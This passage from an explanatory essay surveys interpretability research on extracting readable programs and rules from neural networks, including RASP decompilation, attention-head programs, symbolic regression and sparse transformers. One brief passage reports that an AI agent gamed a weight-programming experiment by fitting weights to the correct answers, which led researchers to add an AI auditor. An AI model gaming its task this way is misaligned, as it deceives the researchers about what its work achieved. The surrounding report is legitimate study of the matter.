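These figures describe fairly old models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its variants account for 58% of the results, and the review stops at July 2025. Current models probably do better on the harder categories. The gap between results on agreement and results on meaning is still informative, because hand-written grammars also began to need knowledge of the world when they moved from agreement to meaning.

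A network can follow a rule without containing one, however, so other studies examine the vectors. In "probing", researchers train a small program to recover information from the vectors, such as each word's part of speech. The program often succeeds, which shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the vectors and see how the model's output changes. In one case, researchers found components of the model Gemma 2B that handle agreement between subject and verb in both English and Spanish. By shifting these components' activity on Spanish sentences towards their activity on English ones, they could switch the predicted verb between singular and plural.

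Only 19% of the studies intervene in this way. Graichen and colleagues conclude that transformers encode a good deal of syntax but that little is known about how they process it. The networks have clearly picked up the regularities of grammar, so the first of Wolfram's three claims holds for grammar. But nobody has yet extracted from a network a grammar that could compete with the one linguists wrote by hand.

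Even the evidence from McCoy and colleagues only partly favours grammatical structure. When they fitted their equation to the vectors at full stops, roles based on word positions worked better than roles based on syntax. This held even when they trained the decoder to draw the sentence's syntactic tree. Syntactic roles did slightly better in the tasks where GPT-OSS transformed sentences. A network may represent a sentence in several ways and use whichever suits the task.

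### Are the symbols really there?

Some critics think this kind of research creates what researchers claim to find. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse it of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They wrote the essay after Pope Leo XIV called in an encyclical for more research into how AI systems work.

Their main example is the history of intelligence testing. Early psychologists noticed that people's scores on different tests were correlated, and used factor analysis to summarize the correlations in a single number. They then treated that number as a real thing in the head, called intelligence. But factor analysis produces a summary from any data. Weatherby and colleagues point out that one could apply it to measurements of oak trees, boat speeds, cats' whiskers and film reviews, and then invent a story about what the result means.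 In *Language Models and Automated Reification*, Recht adds that AI researchers now get language models to invent the stories by asking them to label whatever patterns the analysis produces.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* provides good evidence that interpretability methods can find structure that isn't there. It reports that several popular methods, including probing, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

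Another example is sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few "features" from a long list, in the hope that people can understand each one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common scores for such features can be about as good on a random network as on a trained one. One reason, given in Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, is that methods that look only at the vectors tend to find features that describe the vectors' statistics, which may not be the features the model uses in its computations.

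DISCOVER would be open to the same criticism if its only evidence were that the equation fits. McCoy and colleagues show this with an encoder that has no system of roles, because it gives every combination of letter and position its own random vector. They trained a decoder to read the result. The equation fitted this network almost perfectly on familiar combinations but failed completely on unfamiliar ones. Nearly all the networks that had learned their own encodings fitted the equation on unfamiliar combinations too.

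The editing results are even harder to explain as artefacts. Someone who extracts a factor from oak trees and film reviews can name it anything, because no prediction depends on the name. When McCoy and colleagues change a 3 to an 8 inside GPT-OSS, they predict that the model will answer −34. The roles also come from the researchers' hypothesis, not from a language model that labelled a pattern afterwards. That hypothesis could fail, and it did for several sets of roles and for unfamiliar combinations in arithmetic. An IQ researcher who could raise one person's "intelligence factor" by a chosen amount and correctly predict the new score on every test would have a good answer to the charge of reification.

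The objection still applies to the names of the roles. An equation with more roles than the network needs can still fit, so success doesn't prove that the network uses exactly the roles the researchers chose. The test of swapped edits gives some idea of how closely the two match. With prepositional phrases, edits made for one sentence structure almost never worked on the other, but with relative clauses they worked up to 61% of the time. So what the researchers call "adjective describing the object" is probably, for GPT-OSS, partly a grammatical role and partly a place in the word order.

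## Can parts of a trained network be replaced by readable programs?

McCoy and colleagues' equation replaced GPT-OSS's encoding of its input, but the network still did the arithmetic and the grammar. To see whether a program can do that work too, researchers replace part of a network with a program and measure how much the network's behaviour changes. This replacement test is the most direct test of Wolfram's third claim, because a program that passes is already doing some of the network's job.

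### Whole programs from small networks

The test is easiest to pass when a network does only one simple thing. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out by hand how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that the count starts again at 0 after 112, much as hours start again after 12. The network turns the numbers $a$ and $b$ into angles and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

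$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

for a handful of whole numbers $k$. The right answer to 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. For $c=37$, the bracket equals 113 and every cosine is 1. The wrong answer 38 does almost as well with $k=1$, where it gets 0.998, but with $k=52$ it gets −0.97. Adding up several values of $k$ therefore makes 37 the clear winner.

In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues automated this kind of work for recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running state. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Weights to Code*. A helper network first converts the running state into whole numbers. A search program then looks for short formulas that reproduce the network's behaviour, and these formulas become a Python program. On the 24 whole-number tasks in their comparison, the programs were perfectly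 accurate on 21. The exceptions were dividing by three, tracking a particle in a magnetic field and checking balanced parentheses.

### Decompiling transformers into RASP

Transformers are harder, because they mix many intermediate results in the same vectors. But *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small transformers. RASP is a programming language from 2021 whose commands match the parts of a transformer. One command scores how relevant each position is, and another combines information from those positions, as an attention head does. A third processes each position separately, as a neuron layer does.

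The first stage of the extraction translates the whole network into RASP, with a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. The program for a network with a single head has 13 lines, while the program for one with four layers of four heads has 16,201,616. The translation is exact only if a fixed multiplication can replace layer normalization, a step in which the network rescales its vectors.

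The second stage shortens the program. It puts an adjustable gate on each connection and closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output nearly the same. Where possible, it also replaces the remaining grids of numbers with simple conditions from a library, such as "same token" or "one place earlier". Huang and colleagues count a program as a success if it matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

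The 16-million-line program belongs to a network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. The program shrinks to three lines, which calculate each symbol's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction.

Another network copies lists in which no number repeats, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. Its program first records, at each position, the number just before it. To continue the copy after writing 23, it finds the position in the original list where the recorded number is 23 and outputs the number there, which is 6. Researchers had already found attention heads in real language models that do this.

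A third program handles strings of brackets nested at most four deep, a task much like Wolfram's parentheses experiment. It calculates the shares of the text so far that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. A closing bracket may come next if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the string may end if the two shares are equal. An opening bracket may come next if fewer than four brackets are still open. The program checks this by comparing the difference between the two bracket shares with four times the marker's share, which works because the marker occurs exactly once. In this case, the network did learn the textbook rule, with a limit on depth, through training.

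#### Which networks decompile?

The method worked on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and copying a list backwards. It failed on copying strings with repeated symbols, on parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s) and on adding binary numbers. It also worked on 9 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey an exact rule.

Networks that coped with inputs longer than those they were trained on tended to be the ones that yielded programs. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In the main set of networks for the algorithmic tasks, the ones that yielded programs were exactly those that coped with the longer inputs. Of the 14 formal-language networks that coped with longer inputs, nine yielded programs. The match was also looser when the team trained ten networks for each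 of eight algorithmic tasks, starting from different random weights. On one copying task, all ten coped with longer inputs but only seven yielded programs, and on another task two networks yielded programs although none of the ten coped. A network that gets the right answers only at familiar lengths may therefore have no short program inside it. Six networks had nearly perfect scores at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. Even when a program had to match the network only at the training lengths, the team found one for just three of the six.

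The ten networks that learned to find the most frequent symbol had seven different wiring patterns after pruning, but all ten yielded the same program. This result supports Wolfram's view more than his own rule arrays do, because each training run of those arrays produced a different, complicated arrangement of rules.

However, people already knew short rules for these tasks. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied and covers both grammar and world knowledge. They find it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular jobs, as the copying heads suggest.

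### A transformer designed for extraction

Zhang and colleagues change the network to make programs easier to extract. Their Discrete Transformer keeps every intermediate result as a separate number in its own slot. Each attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each unit in the neuron layers combines just two numbers. At the start of training, the network blends many possible choices, and the blending gradually decreases until each head and unit has fixed inputs. Other researchers skip training and write a network's weights by hand.

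To extract the program, the researchers first check what each head copies. A head may always copy the number a fixed distance back, or the largest or smallest number in a recent stretch. They then record the inputs and outputs of each arithmetic unit and run symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits the data. Finally, they work backwards from the output, replacing each slot with its formula until everything is expressed in terms of the original input.

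For one task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the last two digits differ. The extracted code is full of odd constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to

$$y_t=x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_t x_{t-1}.$$

If both digits are 1, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and if only one of them is 1, it gives 1.

Of the 24 whole-number tasks, the extracted programs were perfect on 20. On the other four, they scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced parentheses, 67% on dividing by three and 2% on the magnetic field. They also fitted five tasks with decimal numbers, such as the height of a falling object, which Michaud's method can't handle. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognizing palindromes, so the benchmark favours their method.

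The design also influences which program the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally uses arithmetic. When the researchers removed its arithmetic units, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head instead. Both programs are correct, so an extracted program can be a true law of the task without being the only one. The design that makes the network readable also makes it weak. Some computations would need more layers as the text gets longer.

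### Programs for attention heads

A language model is far too large for any of these methods to turn it into one program. But it has many separate parts, and Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to replace its attention heads one at a time. They worked on four models: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The method has five steps:

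1. Run the model on simple children's stories from the TinyStories collection and record, for each head, how much attention every token gives to every other token.
2. Summarize the strongest 2.5% of these links as a list, with entries such as "'said' attends to 'me', 0.014".
3. Give the list to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and ask for a Python function that predicts the head's attention from the sentence alone.
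4. Score the function, show the language model the best and worst cases, and ask for one revision.
5. Run the original model with the function's output in place of the head's own attention pattern.

The score is the overlap between the head's real pattern $A$ and the program's prediction $\hat A$:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

If a token gives 70% of its attention to the first token, 20% to the second and 10% to the third, and the program predicts 100% for the first, the overlap is 0.7/(1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 54%. The overlap is therefore lower than the share of attention that the program puts in the right place, which is 70% in this example. An overlap of 69% means that the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

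A short program of this kind might look like this:

```python
def predict_attention(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    attention = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
        earlier = [j for j in range(i) if tokens[j] == tokens[i]]
        if earlier:
            attention[i, earlier[-1]] = 0.8
            attention[i, 0] += 0.2
        else:
            attention[i, 0] = 1.0
    return attention
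```

Each token gives 80% of its attention to the most recent earlier copy of itself and 20% to the first token of the text. If there is no earlier copy, it gives all its attention to the first token. In "my dog saw your dog", the second "dog" would attend mostly to the first "dog", and every other word would attend only to "my".

#### How well the programs fit

The language model wrote fewer than 4,000 candidate programs for about $150. Hayes and colleagues kept 1,664, the total number of heads in the four models, then tested every one on each head and picked the best fit. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although the paper's appendix gives lower figures for the first two, 61% and 67%. The programs fitted BERT worst, because its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, so there are more patterns to predict.

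The best program for a head was almost never the one the language model had written for it. The two differed for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, where heads had a mean overlap of only 28% with the programs written for them. So the language model was rather bad at explaining individual heads, but it produced a good collection of common patterns, and many heads follow one of them fairly closely.

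#### What happened when programs replaced heads

The team first replaced the heads whose programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on the children's stories by as little as 16% on average, or about 0.2 bits per token. The content of the programs clearly mattered. When the team used programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

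The models were also tested on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, and replacing 30–40% of their heads did not lower their scores significantly. But each set had only 200 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score 3 or 4 points higher or lower by chance, and a small loss could go undetected.

#### The comparison with deleting heads

Good scores after a replacement might just mean that the model didn't need the head. Hayes and colleagues checked this by deleting the same heads in the same order. On the multiple-choice tests, GPT-2 did about equally well with programs and with deletions until roughly half its heads were removed. TinyLlama did so until about a third of its heads were removed.

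This probably has to do with the requirement that a head's attention shares add up to 1. A head can't attend to nothing, so when it has nothing useful to contribute, it often gives nearly all its attention to the first token, whose vector adds little to the result. A program can predict this pattern almost perfectly, so these heads are among the first to be replaced. Removing them also affects the model least. First-token programs were the best fit for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads.

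The result at 30–40% is therefore hardly evidence for the programs in GPT-2 and most of the TinyLlama range. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture what up to 30–40% of heads do, which seems too strong. Perplexity gives better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, this was true only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, so the programs seem to capture some of what the heads replaced after that point do.

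### What stayed neural

When a program replaces an attention head, it supplies only the attention shares $\alpha_{ij}$ in the head's output, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a program might send most of the attention at "it" to "chicken". The network's weights still determine $v_j$, the vector that carries information about the chicken to "it". The neuron layers that process this information are unchanged, as are the word embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token.

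GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. About 14 million of them set the attention shares in its 144 heads, so replacing a quarter of the heads makes less than 3% of the network's weights unnecessary. The programs can also call spaCy, a software library that labels parts of speech and grammatical links. Its standard English models are themselves small neural networks, so a program that relies on them is only partly readable.

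In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules to describe the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. They broke each head's output into features with a sparse autoencoder, then looked for pairs of earlier and current tokens that switch a feature on. In their example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. Other rules do the opposite, so "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely. A few features depend on which of two patterns occurs more often.

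About 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most features well, but each head has many features, and the fit was worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all.

### Rules for single neurons

The neuron layers are harder to replace with rules. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) look for rules that predict when a neuron matters. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the vector that a neuron layer outputs.

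To study arithmetic, they first find readable conditions that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, such as the first number being divisible by 3 or the result lying between 175 and 200. They use these conditions to choose test problems, then switch off neurons in large groups by setting them to their average values. If this changes enough answers, they split the group in two and repeat until they reach single neurons. For each neuron they find, they fit a rule that predicts which answers will change when it is switched off.

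Across three models, they found 485 influential neurons for arithmetic, and 241 of these had rules that worked well on unseen problems. However, 310 of the 485 neurons are in GPT-J, which solves only 2% of the problems. The result for Qwen2-7B is more convincing, because that model solves 72% of the problems and 114 of its 135 neurons had good rules. The search also missed some neurons. In one comparison on Qwen2-7B, testing every candidate neuron separately found 160 that could spoil a right answer. The faster search had found 120 of these, including all 48 of the strongest.

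Switching off one of these neurons could also correct a wrong answer. Qwen2-7B had at least one such neuron for 73% of the problems it got wrong. This fits the earlier picture of arithmetic as a collection of rough rules, in which one wrongly applied rule can outweigh the others.

None of these rules could replace a neuron, though. A rule might predict that turning off a particular neuron will change the network's answer to 120 + 60, but it doesn't give the value the neuron should have or the sum. Sovrano and colleagues describe their evidence as showing that a neuron is necessary, which is weaker than showing that the rule can do the neuron's job.

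### How errors accumulate

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) used symbolic regression to replace layers of neurons with formulas. Their method has worked well in physics. They trained a network on moving particles and designed it so that one component could learn only the force between two particles. From that component they recovered the correct force laws, including one in which the force falls with the square of the distance. On a chaotic system, formulas extracted from a network predicted new trajectories better than the network did, which is what Wolfram hopes for.

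The network's design also matters. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers learned to predict the motion of planets accurately, but their predictions implied force laws that differed from sample to sample, and none was Newton's.

They then applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 neuron layers. Each layer takes in a vector of 1,536 numbers, far too many for a formula search, so the researchers compressed the input to 32 numbers and the output to 8. They then searched for a formula for each of the 8. These formulas are short but not easy to understand, because each variable is a mixture of all 1,536 numbers and has no obvious meaning.

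Tan and colleagues first replaced each layer separately to see how much it mattered. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.8. Most replacements raised this by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, but replacing the first layer raised it by 107 points, and replacing the second raised it by 1,982. The team then replaced several layers at once, starting with those whose individual replacement had raised perplexity the least.

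| Neuron layers replaced | Rise in perplexity with formulas | Rise with the layers simply removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 40.8 |

At every step, replacing layers with the formulas does less damage than removing them, so the formulas capture part of what the layers do. For a single layer the advantage is small, and most of the damage from removing the layer remains. Nearly all of the remaining damage comes from the compression, because keeping the original layer but compressing its input and output in the same way does about as much damage. A more accurate formula for the same few numbers would therefore not help much.

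Replacing ten layers together raises perplexity much more than the separate replacements suggest. The increases from replacing the same layers one at a time add up to 4.9 points. Perplexity is a multiplicative measure, so multiplying the individual effects gives a fairer estimate, but even that predicts a perplexity of only about 17, compared with the measured 30.5.

This is probably because the team fitted each formula to the inputs its layer receives in the intact network. Once formulas have replaced several earlier layers, a later one receives slightly wrong inputs, which it was never fitted to, and adds its own error. The same thing could happen with attention programs. Hayes and colleagues blame the lower test scores at high replacement levels mainly on the heads with poor fits, but errors could also build up this way across programs that fit well. So even if replacing any single part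 lowers performance only slightly, a network made entirely of such parts might not work.

Tan and colleagues suggest retraining the rest of the network after the formulas are in place, so that it can adapt to them. This would probably lower the perplexity, as it did in their experiment with the chaotic system. But the retrained layers might learn to correct the formulas' mistakes, so low perplexity would be weaker evidence that the formulas describe what the original layers did.

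## How well do models built from readable parts perform?

Researchers could avoid some of these errors by building a model from readable parts instead of replacing the parts of a finished network. Several groups have tried this. In some systems a person can read every rule, and in others only the last step. The systems that come closest to an ordinary language model in performance are those in which a person can read the least.

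### Writing the weights without training

Someone who knows what a network should compute can choose its weights directly, without training. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent do this. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, starts with the code for a small transformer and writes a function that sets its weights. A fixed program tests the network on 200 examples and reports the score, and the agent then revises its code, usually 30 to 50 times. The agent may not train the network or compute the answer outside it, and another AI model audits every version for violations. The audit was needed because a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fitted the network's weights to the correct answers in one run, which the researchers excluded.

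Thirteen of the 17 tasks have an exact method, such as multiplying five-digit numbers, sorting digits or rewriting "march 3rd 2021" as 2021-03-03. Opus tried each of these twice, and all 26 runs produced a network that got everything right, including 2,000 new examples. On average, Opus reached 99% accuracy within the first tenth of a run's attempts and used the rest to make the network smaller. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 weights, while the transformer that Wolfram trained on parentheses had about 400,000 and still made mistakes.

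#### The greatest common divisor

One of these networks finds the largest number that divides two given numbers, which for 84 and 36 is 12. It uses a method that goes back to Euclid. Any number that divides both $A$ and $B$ also divides their difference, so replacing the pair with $|A-B|$ and the smaller of the two doesn't change the answer:

$$(84,36)\to(48,36)\to(12,36)\to(24,12)\to(12,12)\to(0,12)\to(12,0)$$

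From then on the pair stays the same, and its first number is the answer.

The network does each step with three simple units that turn negative numbers into zero. If $r$ stands for that function, one way to write the step is

$$A'=r(A-B)+r(B-A),\qquad B'=r(B)-r(B-A).$$

For 84 and 36, the three units give $r(48)=48$, $r(-48)=0$ and $r(36)=36$, so the new pair is 48 and 36. The network repeats this block 1,000 times. The pair 999 and 1 needs all 1,000 repeats because each step subtracts only 1.

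Opus also wrote a more compact version that takes bigger steps. Six attention heads read one digit each and multiply it by 100, 10 or 1, which recovers the two numbers. Each round replaces $A$ with its distance from the nearest multiple of $B$ and swaps the two. If $A$ is 84 and $B$ is 36, the nearest multiple is 72, which is 12 away, so the pair becomes 36 and 12. The next round gives 12 and 0. Twelve rounds of four stages each are enough for three-digit numbers, and a last layer writes the digits of the answer.

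Anyone who knows Euclid's method can check what every part of this network is for. But Mehta and colleagues found that Opus mostly translated algorithms people already knew, and a few lines of ordinary code would do the same job as this network. So these networks show that a transformer can contain an exact law, but they don't help anyone find a new one.

A small network can also be hard to follow. The multiplication network has only two attention layers, but it gives one token such a large score that the usual conversion of scores into shares behaves like an exponential function, which the network then uses to multiply. Few people would call this transparent, even though a fresh session of the agent could rebuild the network from a description of fewer than 200 words.

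#### Language tasks

The other four tasks involve English, and nobody knows an exact method for them. The networks for these tasks stayed near 190,000 weights, more than a thousand times the median for the exact tasks, and they were much less accurate.

One task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The best network has one neuron for each of 1,515 hand-written word patterns. A second layer checks for an earlier word like "not" and reverses any positive evidence that follows it, and the last layer adds up the evidence. The network handles "not funny" correctly, but it would probably get "not only funny but moving" wrong unless one of the patterns covered it.

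Another task is to sort questions into six types, such as those whose answer is a person, a place or a number. The network checks for about 400 keyword patterns in order of priority. It labels questions that begin with "who" as asking for a person, and questions that contain "stands for" as asking about an abbreviation. It misclassifies long questions that begin with "what is the" and contain no listed keyword. The Opus networks got 87.3% of the test questions right. ULMFiT, a trained neural network from 2018, got 96.4% on the standard version of the test, so the readable networks' error rate is more than three times as high.

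On the third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the networks scored well above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. On the fourth, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, they scored below it. This is a bad sign for a grammar of meaning, which ought to be good at recognizing when two sentences mean the same thing. Wolfram's discourse language, for example, would turn two such sentences into the same symbols.

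The contrast suggests that arithmetic compresses into a short method, while language, at least as far as the agent could tell, becomes a list of rules. But the comparison isn't quite fair. Accuracy on the language tasks was still improving for about three-quarters of each run, so the agent had less reason to start shrinking the networks. It also had only 30 to 50 attempts, and there might be a better method that no one has thought of. There is also a hint that longer lists perform better. When the team asked for a question-sorting network without describing the original, some sessions wrote rule lists with 207 million weights, and these could score higher than the original.

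### A puzzle solver with no neural network

Opus had already learned Euclid's method, but in the ARC grid puzzles the solver has to find a different rule for each puzzle. Most puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, combine two or more rules.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a solver called AlexNot that contains no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses the examples. A program compresses them well if it is short and makes few errors, so the quantity to minimize is roughly

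$$\text{length of the program}+\text{length of the corrections it needs}.$$

Suppose the example answers contain 300 cells in ten possible colours. Listing every colour would take about 1,000 bits. A 60-bit program that gets two cells wrong needs about 23 more bits to specify those cells and their correct colours, for a total of about 83. A 75-bit program with no errors is therefore better, even though the program itself is longer.

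AlexNot uses an evolutionary search because trying every possible program would take far too long. The search repeatedly alters its candidate programs and favours those that compress best. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide it towards ideas that nearly everyone understands, such as movement, counting, and whether two things are the same. It produces a set of possible answers, each with a rough probability and a program that a person can read.

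AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The top three entries in the 2025 competition scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% on a private set of puzzles, according to ARC Prize, which runs the competition. AlexNot's score was close only to the third, so Case and Danger are a bit generous in describing it as on par with all three. Its low cost is more impressive. AlexNot used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035, while the 2025 winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much.

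Neural networks have improved enormously since then.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% |
| Transformer with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data | about 17% |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 24% |
| AlexNot combined with the 2025 winner | 31.53% |
| Another small network, with 76 million weights | 35.69% |
| Winner of the 2026 competition | 91.25% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. The 17% comes from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), and the 35.69% from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The 2026 winner ran open-source AI without internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). General-purpose models had already passed 90% by July, when Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported such a score for that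 model.

AlexNot is nearly as good as a small neural network and far worse than a large one. This is a serious problem for explicit laws, because AlexNot fails on 87% of ARC puzzles even though each was designed around a short rule that a short program can express. Either its search doesn't find the right program, or its programming language has no short way to express the rule. English may not have a short program at all, and searching for one would be far harder.

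The idea perhaps works better as part of a combined system. Adding AlexNot to the 2025 winner gave a higher score than either got alone, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles. Case and Danger themselves argue for hybrids rather than a return to purely symbolic AI. A variant of their program also rediscovered known differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements, a kind of problem that is much more likely to have a short formula as its solution.

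### Tree-grams

Neither of these systems predicts the next token. An n-gram table does, and it is readable, but there is too little text to fill one in for sequences longer than a few words.

Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, replace the table with a hierarchy of merges, which they call a tree-gram. Each token starts as a vector of $d$ numbers. To merge two neighbours, the model multiplies their vectors number by number and then applies a grid of weights $W$:

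$$h=W(z_1\odot z_2).$$

If the vectors are (2, 3) and (4, 1), their elementwise product (⊙) is (8, 3). Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so "house boat" and "boat house" would have the same product. The model avoids this by first adding a vector for each token's position.

Each merge summarizes a pair of vectors, and the next level merges the summaries. A few vectors move up without being merged. A window of 32 positions shrinks to 17, then 9, 5, 3 and finally 2, so five levels are enough to connect the first token to the last. The model then passes the summaries back down to the last position, where it predicts the next token. Two settings control the whole design: $n$, which limits how many past tokens the model can use, and $d$, which limits how much information each vector can hold.

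The team trained tree-grams on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories, and compared them with many other models. As a reference point, they used the entropy of the next token given a fixed number of earlier tokens, again estimated with large trained networks.

Tree-grams matched this value up to a window of about eight tokens. All the other n-gram models did worse, including smoothed tables of counts and infini-gram, which can look up matching passages of any length in the training text. Beyond eight tokens, tree-grams fell behind deep transformers. When compared with transformers that had the same number of weights, context and number of training steps, tree-grams beat the shallow ones at short contexts but lost to the deeper ones at longer contexts.

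Attention may explain the gap between transformers and tree-grams. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a transformer can connect "it" directly to "chicken" based on what the words are. A tree-gram with a fixed shape merges words by position, so it may not combine the two until a high level, after merging each with its neighbours. Das and colleagues also tested tree-grams that could select from many shapes, but these models relied on only a few, and removing up to 95% of the shapes at each level hardly changed their performance. The team points out that part of the gap could come from poor training methods, since people have spent years tuning transformers and almost no time on tree-grams. Tree-grams also kept improving as $d$ grew, while shallow transformers levelled off.

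However, a tree-gram is much less readable than a table of counts. When it joins "a" to "man", it produces a list of up to about a thousand unnamed numbers, whereas the English Resource Grammar uses a named rule to produce a noun phrase. Training sets the token vectors and the merge weights, and every level also has an ordinary layer of neurons. A reader can see which tokens the model combines and in what order, but not what the result represents. The hierarchy is probably still useful for research, because it lets the team generate artificial text with a known limit on its context and complexity.

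### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make transformers readable by removing nearly all their connections. Each neuron in an ordinary network takes input from thousands of numbers, so tracing what it does is impractical. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

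For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These parts, or circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

The simplest circuit closes quotation marks in code. A string must end with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has nine connections, and two steps explain it completely. At the opening mark, one neuron detects a quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the position where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

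A second circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a list inside another list. This suggests a way to fool the network. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, the same as one open bracket in 20. A long nested list should therefore look like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the network did make this mistake. So did ordinary networks of similar ability, which is good evidence that the explanation captures something real about how such networks count. (It also shows that the network hadn't learned the textbook rule.)

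A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary network of the same ability. The researchers had trouble keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest current models have trillions of weights. They think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They explained only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

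#### Can anyone read the remaining weights?

A readable circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do outside that task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on ordinary text. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function describing those places. One weight mattered mostly around words like "called" and "shouted".

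To score a description, they kept the weight on only where the function indicated that it mattered. This had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance. They also tried keeping the weight on only where the function indicated that it didn't matter, which had to restore no more than 25%. The description had to pass reliably on ten pieces of text that the language model hadn't seen.

In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a short description that held up under testing, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity clearly helps, and among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter had such a description. But even in the best model, most nonzero weights had none. The descriptions that held up cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

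### Networks with named concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, requires only the last step of its network to be readable and accepts that most of the network will not be. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the resulting model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. It is a diffusion model, which means it fills in missing tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing one token at a time.

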